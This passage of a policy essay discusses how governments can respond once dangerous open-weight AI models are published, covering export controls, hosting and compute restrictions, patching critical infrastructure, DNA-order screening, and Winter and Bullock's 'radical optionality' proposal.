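In December the agency had no good way to act on the new evidence about Heron, though it could have restricted a hosted model within a day. The hobbyist's discovery also shows that the agency shouldn't treat a test score as fixed, since people keep finding better ways to use the same weights. The agency might have allowed for this in August by requiring a margin, for instance by approving Heron only if it scored below the open model even with the best known methods.

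### What export controls can still reach

Withdrawing a published model does little by itself. Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open image generator, could produce child sexual abuse material, which people discovered only after its release. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* reports that the model was eventually withdrawn but still circulates.

American export rules largely don't cover published model weights. A January 2025 rule controls the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but exempts any that are already "published", as *The Open Weight Paradox* points out. A developer that needed a licence to send weights to one foreign company could therefore avoid the requirement by publishing them worldwide. According to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*, the government doesn't currently enforce the rule anyway.

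Khawam argues that export controls can work at the right chokepoints. This still applies after a model is published, but the chokepoints are then the companies and machines that people need to use it at scale.

One way to limit the damage is for a government to order companies within its reach to stop hosting the model, since most businesses would rather pay a company to run a large model than run it themselves. Lawfare reports that the Trump administration is considering trade restrictions on Moonshot and liability for US companies that host Chinese models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations have warned against broad restrictions on open models. Several of them profit from open models, but they are right that a broad rule would also take harmless models away from people who rely on them.

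Large-scale computing is another. Even if each of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters takes up only half a byte, the weights need 1.4 terabytes of memory, which takes 18 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Few people own that much hardware, so most would have to rent it, and a government could require rental companies to check who their large customers are. Chips are also easier to control than files. In *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, Sherman (2026) observes that controls on software and data have fared far worse than controls on physical goods.

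Governments can also tell large download sites and app stores to remove a model, and they can forbid companies from selling products built on it. This makes the model harder to find and reduces the money available to improve it.

None of these measures affects a private copy on someone's own machine, a host in a country that doesn't cooperate, or a smaller model distilled from the original. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that mandatory reviews need a ban on models that fail, but it also quotes AI reporter Tony Peng's objection that a US ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers. Peng is mostly right about determined attackers. A ban could still slow careless or casual misusers, who usually choose the easiest service available. A hosting ban should exempt defenders, who use those services too.

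### Protecting the likely targets

Once dangerous weights are public, defenders can do more by protecting the targets than by trying to control the model. How quickly this works depends on who has to act.

Organisations can remain exposed to a software flaw months after a fix is released. In April 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the US National Security Agency. Microsoft had released a fix for the most important flaw they exploited in March, but many organisations still hadn't installed it by May. That month, criminals used the flaw to spread WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded a ransom. It hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted at least a third of England's hospital trusts.

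Installing a fix can take far longer than that. Tenable, a security company, found that 72% of organisations were still vulnerable to Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software, in October 2022, about ten months after the fix came out. Browsers update themselves within days, so an agency with limited staff should focus on hospitals, factories and water companies. It could pay for engineers to install fixes there, which is slower than issuing a warning but more likely to work.

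For biological weapons, the nearest equivalent is screening orders of synthetic DNA. Suppliers compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and refuse suspicious orders. Screening works whichever AI model the customer used, and the agency doesn't need to find the customer's copy of the model.

DNA suppliers can improve their screening in months. In 2025 Bruce Wittmann and colleagues at Microsoft reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign toxins so that screening software often missed them. After they worked with the software's makers on an update, it caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. However, when Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt tested 38 suppliers in 2023 with disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, 36 shipped the DNA. An attacker needs only one supplier, so making every supplier screen properly would help more than catching the remaining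 3%.

Even good screening covers only threats that depend on ordering DNA. The agency should therefore have screening in operation before it approves a release that could help someone make a pathogen.

### Radical optionality

Preparing in advance is the central idea of "radical optionality", a strategy that Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI proposed in April 2026. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now and build up the ability to regulate well later. Their argument applies option value to the government's choices instead of the developer's.

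They start from four assumptions. AI might transform society within ten years, nobody knows how, some government oversight will eventually be necessary, and building competent institutions takes years. They recommend that governments:

- require developers to report on their models and protect employees who raise concerns;
- test models and pay for independent evaluators;
- hire far more technical staff;
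- help companies protect their weights from theft;
- write "if-then" rules, which take effect only when a specified event occurs.

Many of these measures would put little burden on developers. Winter and Bullock estimate that a reporting rule, which the Biden administration proposed and the government later abandoned, would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. The strategy is more radical on public spending. They argue that so much is at stake that a measure is worth funding even if it has a 95% chance of being useless. This argument is too broad, since it would support almost any project with a small chance of helping. The case for particular measures is stronger. The UK gives its AI Security Institute about ten times as much funding as the US gives CAISI, and an agency without enough staff can't finish its reviews on time.

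According to Chatham House, past crises have tended to lead to the use of existing mechanisms and seldom to the creation of new ones. If that holds for AI, a government that hasn't prepared a power to block a release may use whatever powers it already has, as the Commerce Department did with export controls.

The main objection is that the power to respond is of little use after an irreversible act. Winter and Bullock partly concede this. They write that once a foreign power or another group has a model's weights, it can use the model's capabilities as it likes, so they want better protection against theft. But that protection doesn't help when a developer chooses to publish the weights, and they oppose requiring developers to prove safety before building advanced systems.

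If-then rules could cover this gap if they trigger before release. Congress could pass a rule now that requires approval to release a model's weights openly once the model reaches a set score, and the rule would never affect most developers. A rule triggered by serious harm would come too late for the model that caused it, but could still stop the next one from being released.

Winter and Bullock also leave out wider emergency powers, because a government could use them to punish its opponents. They cite the US government's dispute with Anthropic as a warning. The same worry applies to the fast route for raising a class, which is an emergency power. Limiting it to 30 days and a named action, with published reasons and access to a court, would make it much less useful for punishing a company.

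The government also needs time to use its powers, and the eleven days Moonshot left before publishing Kimi K3 were too few. An optionality strategy therefore needs at least one immediate restriction, a requirement that developers give advance notice of any open-weight release that might match the best open model. With a 90-day notice period, a competitor might publish first. Winter and Bullock want measures with a negligible effect on innovation, and this one would have a real effect. Without advance notice, the agency would often first see a dangerous open model when it was published.
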